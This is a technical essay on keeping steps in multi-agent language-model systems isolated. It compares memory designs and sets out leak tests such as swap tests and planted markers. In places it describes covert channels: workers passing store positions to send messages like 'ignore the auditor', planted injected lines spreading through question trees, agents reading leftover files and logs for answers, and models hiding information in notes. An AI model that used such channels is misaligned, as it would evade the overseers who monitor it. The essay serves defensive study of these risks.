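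In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested what LatentMAS's caches carry by swapping them. They gave the first agents four invented facts, such as which code word went with each made-up name, and asked the last agent about one of them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache and 23% to 25% correctly with a cache about irrelevant facts. When it received the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache, so a misdirected cache can mislead the receiving agent.

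On ordinary test questions, which the last agent could answer alone, a cache from the same question helped hardly more than one from a different question. On a set of medical questions, the difference was 0.4 percentage points, while replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points. Much of the cache's benefit therefore did not depend on which question it came from. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports that the content contributed more in some cases. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 15 points from the relay, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem.

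A small gain in accuracy doesn't show that little information is passing between agents. On the same model, LatentMAS's caches delivered private facts almost perfectly but added almost nothing to accuracy on ordinary questions. Other designs transmit less. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer when they ran the private-facts test on Cache-to-Cache, though they tested only one released pair of models.

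### Can a computation learn about its surroundings?

In *Side-channels*, a 2022 post, the AI safety researcher davidad argues that it is possible to stop a program from learning anything beyond its inputs. A program can always leak information outwards, through heat, timing or its results. But if it computes a deterministic function correctly, its result can't depend on the machine it runs on or on anything nearby. The program must have no clock, network, random numbers or other source of nondeterminism, and the computer needs memory that corrects errors.

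Commenters doubted that real computers reveal so little about how they work. One pointed out that rounding errors can reveal how a computer divided up a sum, for example between eight processor cores. davidad replied that binary arithmetic of this kind would be natural for almost any computer, so it reveals little. The commenter answered that the information from many small design choices adds up, and that nobody knows how many bits a capable AI would need.

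The commenter redex brought up Spectre, a family of attacks in which a program reads data it shouldn't have access to by exploiting the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they will be needed. davidad argued that such attacks need a timer or a substitute for one. redex agreed that removing timers would help a lot, but suspected that a program could build a crude clock from hardware faults, such as memory cells that flip when it writes to their neighbours often enough. redex also found the argument somewhat circular, because ruling out all nondeterminism obviously rules out learning from it.

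Others mentioned cosmic rays, which can flip bits in memory. davidad cited error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so even the highest figures imply only 0.06 faults, and a random fault carries almost no information about the world. This reply is convincing. The objection about hidden clocks is harder to dismiss, but it concerns a program trying to break out, and most builders have a more basic problem to solve first.

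Ordinary model servers aren't deterministic. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines, which attributes most of the variation to changes in load. A busy server processes more requests in each batch, and the batch size affects how the server rounds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change an answer even if the server shares no cache and always picks the most likely word. Thinking Machines published code that removes this effect. davidad thought an AI lab could make its computations deterministic without a noticeable loss of speed, but didn't expect any lab to do so by default.

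The argument also shows only that a step is unaffected by things that aren't its inputs. A cache from an earlier prompt is an input, even if the design doesn't list it as one, and a deterministic model will use whatever traces the cache contains.

### Rules for safe reuse

- Reuse a stored answer only if the whole context matches exactly, including the instructions, the model version and the data the worker was allowed to open. Make a fresh call for every vote.
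- Record which steps have used each stored answer, so that whoever finds an error can rerun all of them.
- Reuse KV caches only for identical beginnings, and keep a separate cache for each user or task. Don't give workers a clock, and set time limits long enough that a slow reply never turns into an error.
- If the cost makes it necessary to reuse passages behind different text, compute each passage's cache alone and keep that original unchanged. Never save a repaired cache for later requests, because it contains traces of the prompt it came from.
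- Pass a cache as a message only to a step that may know everything the sender has read. Deleting the part for a private sentence isn't enough, since the tokens after it have already absorbed some of its content.
- Store every cache that serves as a message along with the text log. An overseer who can't read it can still replace it with another and see whether the answer changes.

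## Choosing between append-only, read-only and subtree-scoped memory

A builder who lets workers share a store has to decide who may write to it, whether anyone may change existing entries, and who may read which parts. The same rules can apply to a folder, a database or a cache. Each rule blocks some of the routes by which information passes between steps and leaves others open.

### Why Ought wanted data that never changes

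In Ought's question trees, a worker has one job: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." That agent is her parent. The worker assigned 50 × 5019 can do this without thinking about anyone else, because her answer goes only to her parent.

Suppose instead that all the workers share a note that anyone may change, and it says "round to the nearest thousand". The worker on 50 × 5019 thinks this is a mistake. Deleting the line might help her parent, but a worker in another branch may rely on it, and another may already have rounded half of her own results. To be helpful, she would have to weigh the effects on workers she can't see and whose tasks she doesn't know. Ought therefore preferred functional data structures, in which a worker makes a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. The new version goes to her parent, who decides what to do with it.

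Ought's basic workspaces are similarly append-only. Each action and its result go at the end of the record, and earlier entries don't change.

### Edits and persistent workspaces

An append-only record eventually becomes too long for a worker who has only 15 minutes. Ought considered dividing the workspace into named slots called registers. A worker can ask a question and direct the answer to register A, where it replaces whatever A held. The workspace then stays short, and each worker is responsible for only one small change, but the next worker can't see what A used to contain.

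A workspace closes once it has sent its answer, so edits can no longer fix its mistakes. Ought's remedy was to keep all workspaces open. Each starts with an empty answer, and workers take turns making a small improvement or passing. A changed answer makes the parent workspace stale, as described earlier, and a changed question makes the child workspace stale, so corrections can travel in both directions.

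In this arrangement, a program has to choose which workspace comes next, because each worker sees only one. If the program favours workspaces with recent changes, the order of work depends on what other workers did, and a worker with a clock or a counter might notice. Ought thought that looping over all the workspaces might be good enough in theory. A fixed loop is slow, but it would also remove this channel between workers. Ought was less sure how to handle budgets. Its best guess was to give each sub-question a small budget at first and mark its workspace as stale whenever the budget grew.

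With persistent workspaces, as with immutable data, a change reaches distant workers only through the parents and children in between. But persistent workspaces weaken another property of immutable data, because a worker who has answered can later get a revised question, which may reflect something from anywhere in the tree.

Patchwork, the command-line program, doesn't support edits, so a worker can correct a question only by asking a new one. Its documentation names two common cases that should be easy: asking again with a larger budget and asking again about a slightly different object. Ought treated immutability as a strong default, but wrote that the designers should reconsider real edits if immutable data can't handle such cases well.

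### Pointers that only one worker can hold

Immutable data doesn't suit a world that changes when workers act on it. Looking something up in Wikipedia is mostly harmless, because the article will probably be the same an hour later. But if two workers both write to a user, the second worker's message arrives in a conversation that now includes a message that worker hasn't seen.

Ought's first idea was a special pointer that nobody can copy. Suppose the top worker holds `&1`, which stands for the conversation:

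1. She passes `&1` to a worker below and loses access to it herself.
2. That worker uses `&1` to ask the user which year the report covers. This uses up the pointer, so no one can send a second message with it.
3. The user's reply comes with a new pointer, `&2`, which stands for the conversation as it is now.
4. The worker returns the answer and `&2` to the top worker, who can continue the conversation or hand it to someone else.

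At most one worker can act on the conversation at a time, and an overseer can list the holders in order. This prevents collisions, but one worker can still influence another because the outside world serves as shared state. For example, the user remembers the first question and may answer the second differently because of it.

The alternative is to rerun everything after each reply from the user. The top-level task contains a pointer to all observations so far, and the system works out one message to the user. When the reply arrives, the system adds it to the observations and starts again. Each run gets a fixed list of observations, so no worker has to deal with a changing world. To avoid repeating work, Ought suggested persistent workspaces, so that the system recomputes only the parts that depend on the new reply. This reuses results from earlier runs, so it carries the risks of any cache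 that reuses answers for similar but not identical contexts.

### Append-only memory

In append-only memory, workers can add records but can't change or delete them, so no worker can alter another's note, cover up a mistake or replace a log with a later one. If the program numbers the records and stores the writer's name with each, a single number also identifies what a step could have read. For example, a step that began when the store held 212 records could have read only records 1 to 212.

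For the addition of 1 to 1011, which left only 1100 on the tape, an append-only store would contain this:

```
1  start       1011
2  worker 1    1010
3  worker 2    1000
4  worker 3    1100
```

This restores the history, but each worker now has to copy the whole number and therefore sees all of it. She could instead append only her change, such as "digit 1 is now 0", but then the next worker, or a program, has to find the latest entry for the digit she needs.

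Preventing workers from erasing anything does not in itself limit what they can compute. In 1957, Hao Wang proved that a machine that can never remove a mark is universal. It has only four instructions: move left, move right, mark the current square, and jump to another instruction if the square has a mark. Wang's method caused an exponential slowdown. Neary, Woods and colleagues (2013), in *Wang's B machines are efficiently universal, as is Hasenjaeger's small universal electromechanical*, showed that such a machine needs at most on the order of *t*³ steps to imitate *t* steps of an ordinary Turing machine with a binary tape.

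The imitation first uses a machine that has ordinary Turing-machine rules but never turns a 1 back into a 0. It represents each digit of the original tape by three squares:

- The first square has a mark if the original machine is currently reading this digit.
- The other two are 10 for the digit 0 and 01 for the digit 1.

1011 becomes 001 010 001 101 when the last digit is under the head. The machine can't turn 01 into 10, because that would mean erasing a mark. Instead, it carries out each step by copying the tape onto fresh squares to the right and making the change in the copy. Copying up to *t* digits by going back and forth takes about *t*² steps, so simulating *t* steps takes about *t*³. Wang's machine can then simulate this one with only a constant slowdown. A computation of 1,000 steps could take on the order of a billion.

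Wang's machine may mark any blank square, so it is slightly less restricted than a store that grows only at the end. The conclusion still holds for such a store, because each worker can append a complete new version and the next can ignore all but the latest. The Lag systems that language models ran also only needed to add text at the end. Without deletion, the group may need more time or space, but it can still do everything it could before.

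In append-only memory, storage space is a smaller problem than reading the records or removing bad ones. If MAKER had kept every position of its 20 disks, at 32 bits per position, the full history of over a million moves would take about 4 megabytes. An instruction injected in record 12 is still there for a worker that starts at record 12,000, whereas in a scratchpad it might have been overwritten by then. The hospital's staff could append a correction saying that the manager's definition applied only to one report, but a search might return the definition without the correction. The store also cannot delete private information when a user asks.

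A program can deal with most of this by showing the workers a view of the store that omits replaced records. The overseer keeps the full history, and the workers see only the current state. But this makes the view editable in practice, because anyone who can add a replacement can hide the original record from the workers.

### Read-only memory

With read-only memory, the builder fills the store before the task starts, and workers can only read it. It might hold a set of laws, a company's manuals or a frozen copy of some code. Workers can't change the text, so they can't use the store to signal to each other unless reading leaves a trace. Some file systems record when somebody last opened a file, and a worker who can see that time can learn what an earlier worker read.

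The store can still cause harm. If somebody planted an instruction on one of its pages beforehand, every worker that opens that page will read it. The workers' steps are still isolated under the definition, since the store is the same declared input for all of them, but the workers may all fail together.

What a line of workers can do with such a store depends on the notes they pass on. Suppose each worker sees one character and receives an 8-bit note, then passes on a new 8-bit note and has the program move the window one place left or right. This line of workers is a two-way finite automaton, meaning it can go back over its input. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that going back doesn't let a finite automaton recognise anything more. The workers can check whether a contract contains the word "refund", but they can't match arbitrarily deep brackets, because 8 bits only let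 them count to 255. The result holds only if the size of the note and the amount each worker reads stay fixed as the store grows.

If the note can also hold a few positions in the store, the line of workers has logarithmic space, because a position among *n* characters takes log₂ *n* bits (20 bits for a million characters). *A survey of space complexity* describes the standard machine behind this term, which can read its input tape in both directions but not change it, and writes only on separate work tapes. The workers' note takes the place of the work tapes. They can now match the brackets by counting, or compare two distant paragraphs letter by letter while keeping a position in each.

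In both cases, the line can take only a limited number of useful steps. The store never changes, so if workers always react the same way to what they see, the line will loop forever once a combination of note and window position repeats. With 8-bit notes and a million characters, there are 256 million such combinations. Adding two stored positions to the note raises this to 256 × 10¹⁸, which is far more steps than anyone will run but still polynomial in *n*.

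Workers can also use positions to send messages. A worker can't write "ignore the auditor" into the store, but if those words occur anywhere in it, she can pass on their position. A large store contains many usable sentences, and 20 bits are enough to pick a starting point among a million characters. A builder who wants short notes to prevent planning should therefore restrict both the number of bits and which positions workers may pass on.

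The main drawback of read-only memory is that workers can't save what they learn. If the manual is wrong about the login test, every worker has to rediscover the error unless the builder updates the store between tasks. That update is a write, and someone has to decide what goes into it.

So far the workers have run in a line, but they can probably solve more problems with the same store if they can ask sub-questions and wait for the answers. In *Subclasses of Ptime interpreted by programming languages*, Bhaskar, Kop and Simonsen study "cons-free" programs, which can read their input but can't build new data structures. These programs decide exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. If they can only pass control on, like workers in a line, and never return to a waiting call, they decide exactly the problems solvable in logarithmic space, which computer scientists generally believe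 is a smaller class. The extra power comes from the waiting workers, since each holds information while the others work.

### Subtree-scoped memory and Cook's theorem

In subtree-scoped memory, a worker can read only her own notes and those of workers below her. When she asks a sub-question, her notes are kept, but the worker who receives the question can't see them. The same happens if that worker asks a sub-question in turn, so the notes form a stack in which only the top set is in use. *Context-Free Grammars with Storage* (2014) defines a store of this kind for recursive procedures. Each cell holds the name of a procedure and the value passed to it, and the machine can access only the top cell.

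Cook (1971), in *Characterizations of pushdown machines in terms of time-bounded computers*, worked out what such a stack adds. Take a machine with *S*(*n*) bits of working memory for an input of length *n*, where *S*(*n*) is at least log *n*. Give it a stack that can grow without limit and doesn't count as working memory. It can then solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve within

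2^(*c* · *S*(*n*)) steps, for some constant *c*.

*Symmetry Coincides with Nondeterminism for Time-Bounded Auxiliary Pushdown Automata* (Allender and Lange, 2014) states that auxiliary pushdown automata with logarithmic working memory and no limit on running time solve exactly the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. This holds whether or not the machine may guess.

The proof of the upper limit uses what Cook called a surface configuration. *Realizable Paths and the NL vs L Problem* (2010) defines this as the machine's state, its working memory, the positions of its heads and the top symbol of the stack. What happens between putting an item on the stack and taking it off again depends only on the surface configuration at the start, because the machine can't reach anything further down. So a table with one row per surface configuration can replace the stack, however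 high it grows. The table serves as a cache of finished answers, like the one described earlier. If a surface configuration takes 20 bits, the table has about a million rows.

The surface configuration includes the position in the input, which alone takes log *n* bits, so *S*(*n*) must be at least that large. *How Can Size, Ceiling, and Time Bounds Affect the Complexity of Nonuniform* (2026) notes that Cook's argument doesn't apply below this size.

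If each workspace can hold a polynomial rather than a logarithmic amount of text, the formula gives EXP, the class that Hubinger's trees of short questions could reach without pointers. Hubinger proved a lower bound, and Cook's theorem adds the matching upper bound, provided that no single step is harder than EXP and that the size limit covers everything in a worker's workspace, including what she copies up from below. If workers can keep unlimited notes and open them piece by piece, one workspace can serve as a Turing machine's tape, and the upper bound no longer holds.

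These results allow the stack to become enormously deep. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that with a fixed number of levels, a model that calls itself on sub-problems can solve only what a model could solve by repeatedly summarising a single context of about the same size. For contexts of polynomial size, that means PSPACE instead of EXP. Limiting the running time also restricts what can be solved. Allender and Lange report that any problem a deterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory, a stack and polynomial time can also be solved by an ordinary machine in polynomial time with about log² *n* bits of memory. A builder who wants to restrain a question tree therefore gets more from limiting depth and total calls than from subtree scoping alone.

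Yang and colleagues also compared this kind of memory with two others on small Go boards. They trained three copies of a model with 3.18 million parameters to reproduce the search an exact solver uses to prove who wins. The first copy wrote everything into a single text. The second used a method called PENCIL, which let it erase its intermediate reasoning and keep summaries. The third started each sub-problem in a separate context and returned only "win" or "lose".

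| Memory | Search reproduced, familiar length | Search reproduced, longer than in training | Right winner | Right winner with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing text | 73.4% | 1.0% | 96.9% | 81.6% |
| One text with erasing | 71.0% | 5.6% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| Separate contexts | 91.8% | 38.5% | 99.2% | 96.9% |

The comparison is unusually well controlled, since the models, the solver's searches and the number of training updates were the same. It is also very narrow, because Go on a 4 × 4 board divides neatly into sub-problems and the parent needs only a child's verdict, not the reasoning behind it. For an overseer, the last two columns matter most. All three models nearly always named the right winner, but the one with a single growing text often did so without a valid proof.

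Subtree scoping causes repeated work. If eight workers in different branches need the same exchange rate, they look it up eight times, and they may get different rates if it changes in the meantime. Their common ancestor can look up the rate first and include it in the questions it passes down, but this requires knowing in advance that the workers will need it.

### Fifteen workers in a tree

Take a tree in which every worker asks two others, down to the fourth level:

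```
                    1
          2                   3
     4         5         6         7
   8   9    10   11   12   13   14   15
```

If all 15 workers share one store, each can read what the other 14 wrote, which makes 15 × 14 = 210 writer-reader pairs. With subtree-scoped memory, worker 1 can read what 14 others wrote, workers 2 and 3 can read what six others wrote each, and workers 4 to 7 can read what two others wrote each. The total is 14 + 12 + 8 = 34 pairs, about a sixth as many.

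The 34 pairs cover only reading from the store, but questions also carry information down the tree. Suppose worker 8 reads a web page with the planted line "all prices exclude tax" and includes it in her answer. Worker 4 repeats it to worker 2, who repeats it to worker 1. Worker 1 then adds it to her question to worker 3, who passes it to worker 6, who passes it to worker 12. Worker 12 can't read anything worker 8 wrote, but her answer now depends on the planted line.

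How many pairs can influence each other in this way depends on the order of the questions:

| How parents ask | Pairs with possible influence |
|---|---|
| Both questions before reading either answer | 68 |
| The left question first, then the right one after reading the answer | 139 |
| With follow-up questions to workers who have already answered | 210 |

In the first case, workers can influence each other only up and down the branches. There are 34 such pairs, and influence runs both ways in each, which gives 68 routes of influence. Another 71 pairs consist of workers in different branches. In the second case, the worker on the left in each of these pairs can also influence the one on the right, which raises the total to 68 + 71 = 139. With follow-up questions or Ought's persistent workspaces, the worker on the right can influence the one on the left as well, which brings the total back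 to 210.

Subtree scoping lets information spread but determines which workers have to pass it on. The line about tax went through workers 4, 2, 1, 3 and 6, each of whom could have dropped it, and a log of questions and answers contains every copy. All information passing from the left half of the tree to the right half goes through worker 1, so checking her second question covers 49 of the 139 pairs. In a common store, those 49 pairs would be separate routes, and no worker would have to pass anything on.

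If each of the five carriers independently repeated the line half the time, it would reach worker 12 in about 3% of cases. But copies of one model tend to react alike, so if worker 4 repeats the line, the rest may well repeat it too. Restricting the form of the messages is more dependable. In the Go experiment, a child could return only one of two words, so it couldn't pass on a planted sentence.

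Asking both questions at once is the easiest improvement, because it halves the number of pairs and saves time. It works only when the second question doesn't depend on the first answer, which is always true in the multiplication tree but almost never true in a search for the cause of a bug.

### Snapshots for each round

Builders can combine these rules, for example by dividing the work into rounds and making the store read-only during each round and append-only between rounds. At the start of a round, the program freezes a copy of the store. Each worker reads this copy and writes to a private draft. When all the workers have finished, the program adds their drafts to the store and freezes a new copy for the next round.

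Workers in the same round can't affect each other through the store, and the order in which they finish doesn't affect what they read. An overseer can identify the shared part of a step's input by its snapshot number. All 210 pairs can communicate again from the next round on, but only slowly. With one snapshot a day, the agents that used OpenAI's package repository as a message board couldn't have read a question posted on Monday until Tuesday, or the reply until Wednesday. They could still have left each other long messages, so snapshots also need a size limit.

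Every worker also has to wait for the slowest one. When several workers see the same obvious next task in a round, they will all do it, as the agents writing the C compiler did with the kernel bug. Somebody therefore has to assign the tasks in advance.

### Private branches with a reviewed merge

Programmers already use a stricter combination. Each worker gets a private copy of the store, called a branch, and can change it freely. The changes reach other workers only after a reviewer accepts them into the shared version. Corruption in one worker therefore stays in that worker's branch unless a reviewer accepts a bad change.

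The compiler agents also worked in private copies, but they merged their own changes, with only automatic tests as a check. A reviewer can also catch misleading notes, but she becomes a target herself because she has to read whatever the worker wrote. Suppose each harmful change has an independent 15% chance of getting past her, the rate for planted records under Torres and colleagues' strictest policy with stronger models. If an attacker makes 20 attempts, she has a 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, chance of blocking them all. Review therefore works best with a limit on how many proposals one source can make and a quick way to undo a merge.

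Two smaller channels are easy to miss. When a merge fails because another worker has changed the same line, the first worker learns something about a branch she can't read. Two workers could use such failures to send each other bits, as they could with the open files on Lampson's list. The reviewer's comments can also leak information, because she has seen other branches and may mention them. A builder can close the first channel by having the merge program handle conflicts without reporting them, and narrow the second by limiting the reviewer to "accept" or "reject".

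Review also takes time, which limits how often workers can share anything. It suits changes that many later steps will rely on, such as tool descriptions and project-wide instructions, but it is probably too slow for intermediate notes.

### Adding a read-only store to the others

Keeping the instructions in a read-only store works with every other design, and it prevents the attack on Schuurmans's machine in which one reply replaces the program. Workers with read-only instructions and an append-only notebook can still compute anything a Turing machine can. In the 1960s, the logician Gisbert Hasenjaeger built a machine from relays with two read-only tapes and one tape on which it could never erase a mark. Neary and colleagues confirmed that it can simulate any Turing machine reasonably fast.

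In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues added a read-only text to separate contexts. The task was to decide whether a logic puzzle has a solution, and each call received the original puzzle along with its own sub-problem. A model with 3 billion parameters got 95% of the medium puzzles right. On hard puzzles, which it had never trained on, it got 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Much larger models got at most 64.8% on the medium puzzles, but they were only prompted, not trained on this kind of search. The result shows that the combination works, but not how much the shared text contributed. The shared text also weakens isolation, because each call includes the overall problem, which lets the model guess what answer is wanted.

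### The designs compared

The table rates each design on the three benefits that isolation should bring. The ratings assume that the program enforces the rules and that workers cannot write anywhere else.

| Design | Overseer can inspect every influence on a step | Plans can't outlast a step | A corrupted step can't affect others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common store that anyone can edit | Only with a log of all reads and all old versions | No | No |
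| Append-only | Yes, with a log of which records each step read | No | No, but an overseer can trace what it wrote |
| Read-only | Yes, by checking the store once and then the notes workers hand on | Mostly, if the notes are a few bits long and contain no positions | Only through its notes and answers |
| Subtree-scoped | Yes, with a log of questions, answers and reads from below | No, since questions and answers can carry them | Partly, since its parent has to pass the effect on |
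| Snapshot for each round | Yes, from the snapshot and the worker's own messages | No, but workers can coordinate only once per round | Until the round ends |
| Private branches with a reviewed merge | Yes for accepted changes, less so for hints from reviews and failed merges | Only if the reviewer recognises them | Until the reviewer accepts a bad change |
| Single-holder pointer to the outside world | Yes for the list of holders, no for what the world remembers | No | No, since its actions change what the next holder finds |

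## Testing whether the steps are still isolated

A design keeps steps apart only if the program enforces its rules and workers can't write anywhere else. A builder can't safely assume either in a running system, because tools, servers and updates keep adding unplanned places to write. The builder can check whether the steps are still isolated by listing these places and then running experiments on them.

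### Listing the channels

Take one step and write down everything that could have changed before it ran. For each place, record who writes to it, who reads it, how long its contents last and whether a person can read them. Typical entries look like this:

| Place | Who writes | Who reads | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Parents and children | Each other | Until the task ends | Yes |
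| Scratchpads and shared files | Any worker with access | Any worker with access | Until somebody deletes them | Yes |
| Long-term memory | The agent or a memory program | Later sessions | Months or years | Mostly |
| Open tool sessions, such as a shell or browser | Whoever used the session before | Whoever uses it next | Until a restart | Partly, by listing variables and cookies |
| Databases, tickets and calendars | Workers, people and other programs | Anyone with access | Years | Yes |
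| Temporary and backup files | Tools, often unasked | Any worker on the same machine | Until a clean-up | Yes, if somebody knows they exist |
| Error logs | Tools and the platform | Workers looking for a bug | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Caches | The server | Later calls | Minutes or hours | Stored answers yes, KV caches no |
| The public web | Websites that save searches | Any agent that searches | Indefinitely | Yes |
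| Models trained on the transcripts | The training program | Every call to the new model | Until the developer replaces the model | No |

Designers tend to account for files and memory but overlook what tools write automatically. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents test software, the program that prepared the workspaces sometimes left backup copies of the files it had changed. Agents read such copies in 383 of 4,800 workspaces. Agents also look for leftovers, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that some searched the platform's own files and logs for answers.

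An agent's search queries can outlast its session. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses a finding from Anthropic's BrowseComp tests that some commercial websites automatically turned agents' queries into permanent public pages. A later agent may learn from these pages what an earlier one was looking for. Office records such as tickets and spreadsheets have a similar effect, and according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), later agents and people may treat them as settled evidence.

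Training is the slowest channel and the hardest to undo. If a developer trains a new model on old transcripts, one worker's note can affect every call to that model, and deleting the note won't remove its effect. Christiano's iterated distillation uses this channel on purpose.

Recording how stored information enters a context also helps. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes information the system loads by default from information a worker sees only after searching or opening a file. Information loaded by default is worth testing first because it reaches every session.

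Documentation alone isn't enough to fill in the table. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where the documentation didn't show whether code or only an instruction enforced a limit. In these tests, the shell could still write to a file that the file tool had blocked, and a background process could keep running after the agent reported stopping it. A builder should therefore try, from inside a step, to write to every place the step isn't supposed to reach.

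### Swapping what another step knew

The definition of isolation can be turned into an experiment almost word for word. To test the step 50 × 5019 in the multiplication tree:

1. Save a clean copy of the whole system.
2. Run the worker on 300 × 5019 as usual and save the system as version A.
3. Restore the clean copy, run the same worker with an extra instruction in its context, such as "round to the nearest thousand", and save the system as version B.
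4. Give the worker on 50 × 5019 exactly the same declared inputs many times in each version, restoring the version before every run. Mix the A and B runs at random, so that a busy server affects both equally.
5. Compare how often each output occurs. Count tool calls, files and the number of sub-questions as outputs too.

If the tested step is a parent, its declared inputs include its children's answers. The experimenter has to insert the same answers in both versions, or the test will only detect the answers that children are supposed to pass to their parent.

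Language model outputs vary so much that two will often differ even when nothing has leaked. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested whether a customer's income affected a product offer when the model wasn't allowed to use it. When they changed only the income, 58 of 60 pairs of outputs differed, but all 120 pairs with the same income differed too, so the differences weren't evidence of a leak. When they compared fixed categories, such as the product tier, they found no link to income. They also ran a control in which the model was allowed to choose the tier by income, because finding no link may just mean that the test can't detect one.

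Bounite and Iklassov measured the same background variation on Agent Security Bench, an existing set of attacks on AI agents. Two identical runs gave different verdicts in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. A leak that changes 5% of verdicts is easy to miss in this noise. Counting disagreements between pairs of runs can miss a leak even with a lot of data. If a case succeeds 50% of the time in version A and 60% in version B, an A run and a B run disagree half the time. Two A runs also disagree half the time, so the difference is visible only in the success rates.

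The verdicts also have to be compared case by case. When Bounite and Iklassov changed the hash seed for Gemma-3-27B, 7.0% of the verdicts changed, but the overall rate of successful attacks stayed at 8.2% because the changes cancelled out.

For small effects, they recommend a randomisation test. Suppose a builder runs the full set of cases six times in version A and six times in version B. There are 924 ways to divide the twelve results into two groups of six. If every A result is higher than every B result, only two of those divisions produce a difference that large, so it would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. In simulations with a planted effect of three percentage points, this test detected the effect in all 2,000 attempts, while a standard test on single runs detected it in 29.5%.

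### Planting a marker

The swap test can show that information got through, but not by which route. To trace the route, a tester can put a harmless made-up marker, such as "violet-heron-4821", into one step and search for it in the prompts, tool calls, files, logs and answers of all later steps. If each store and each run has a different marker, a single match identifies the source. A marker in a later prompt proves that the information arrived there, and the swap test can then show whether it makes any difference.

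An exact search misses anything a model has rephrased. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared ways of detecting private data in what agents wrote. Searching for planted markers never raised a false alarm but found only 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for data such as identity numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93.4%. The full set of methods also flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, or about 14 in every 300, so a builder who uses a judge also needs runs without a marker for comparison.

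Another way to catch rephrased information is to plant an invented fact and ask a later worker a question that can't be answered without it, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that models tend to correct false facts but keep planted preferences, so a builder who planted only a false statement about a well-known city could miss the leaks in a very leaky system. It is safer to plant something the model can't check, along with a harmless preference such as an unusual date format.

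### How many runs are enough

A random marker practically never appears by chance, so one match is proof. If a leak shows up in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a leak in 1% of runs, 298 runs fall just short of a 95% chance, and 299 are enough.

| Leak shows up in | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
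|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the search detects every leak. If it detects only 8% of leaks, a leak that occurs in 1% of runs is detected in only 0.08% of runs, and the builder needs 3,744 runs. With a search that detects 93.4% of leaks, the builder needs 320. Spending money on a better search can therefore save a lot of runs.

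After 299 runs without a match, the leak rate could still be just under 1%. At a million calls a day, that would be nearly 10,000 leaks a day. The runs also have to be independent. If all 299 start from the same saved state and the leak happens only when the disk is full, the builder learns little more from them than from a single run.

The swap test needs many more runs, because the output that would indicate a leak can also occur without one. A builder needs about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000. It therefore makes sense to look for routes with markers first and save the swap test for steps where an undetected influence would do the most harm.

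### Clearing one store at a time

If a test finds an influence, emptying the stores can show which one carries it. The builder should restore a clean copy of each store from outside the system, because an agent told to forget something may leave copies of it behind.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, this way on 1,600 tasks. In the first chat, a user made a questionable claim. Mao and colleagues then deleted the conversation, the temporary tool outputs and the cache, leaving only the files the agent had chosen to save. In the second chat, answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it.

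Agents also failed in 35.6% of runs where nothing had been saved. Since everything else was deleted, the first chat could hardly have caused these failures, and Mao and colleagues attribute them to the new questions. Without this baseline, the leak would look about twice as large. Even the remaining difference may be an overestimate, because an agent might be more likely to save claims it would have agreed with anyway. An intervention by Mao and colleagues gives better evidence. When they firmly told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs with nothing saved.

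Clearing stores one at a time can miss a leak that has two routes. Suppose an instruction is in both a shared file and long-term memory. Deleting only one copy changes nothing because the other still works, so each store looks harmless. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed on planted goals through shared files when researchers switched off the memory tool. A builder can catch this by also emptying every store and restoring each one alone. For ten stores, the two tests together take 22 conditions: everything present, everything empty, each store removed alone and each store restored alone. Testing every combination would take 1,024.

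Sometimes information leaks between steps through a shared prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, controlled through a single model call. When an attacker's instruction appeared only in Alice's observations, it also affected Bob in 60% of runs in one experiment and 100% in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a planner and a memory. However, each condition had only five runs, and five runs without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of up to 45%.

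A leak may also have little effect. The *PBT-Bench* team compared runs in which agents had read the leftover backup files with runs on the same problems in which they hadn't, and found no detectable difference in scores. The team still deleted the files and repeated 672 runs, which was sensible because the same kind of file can be harmless in one project and contain the answers in another.

### What a clean result leaves open

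Tests cover only the situations the builder tried. If information leaks only when a task mentions a certain customer, a million runs on other tasks won't reveal it. Bounite and Iklassov found 1.5 to 2.3 times as many affected verdicts with three to six seeds as with two, and a seed is much simpler to vary than another worker's knowledge. Test cases should include crashes, retries, nearly full contexts and several workers running at once, because that is when programs reuse old files and sessions.

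Language models can also hide information in notes that look ordinary, so reading or searching the notes can't prove that nothing is hidden in them. The swap test can detect hidden information, but only if that information changes what a later step does during the test.

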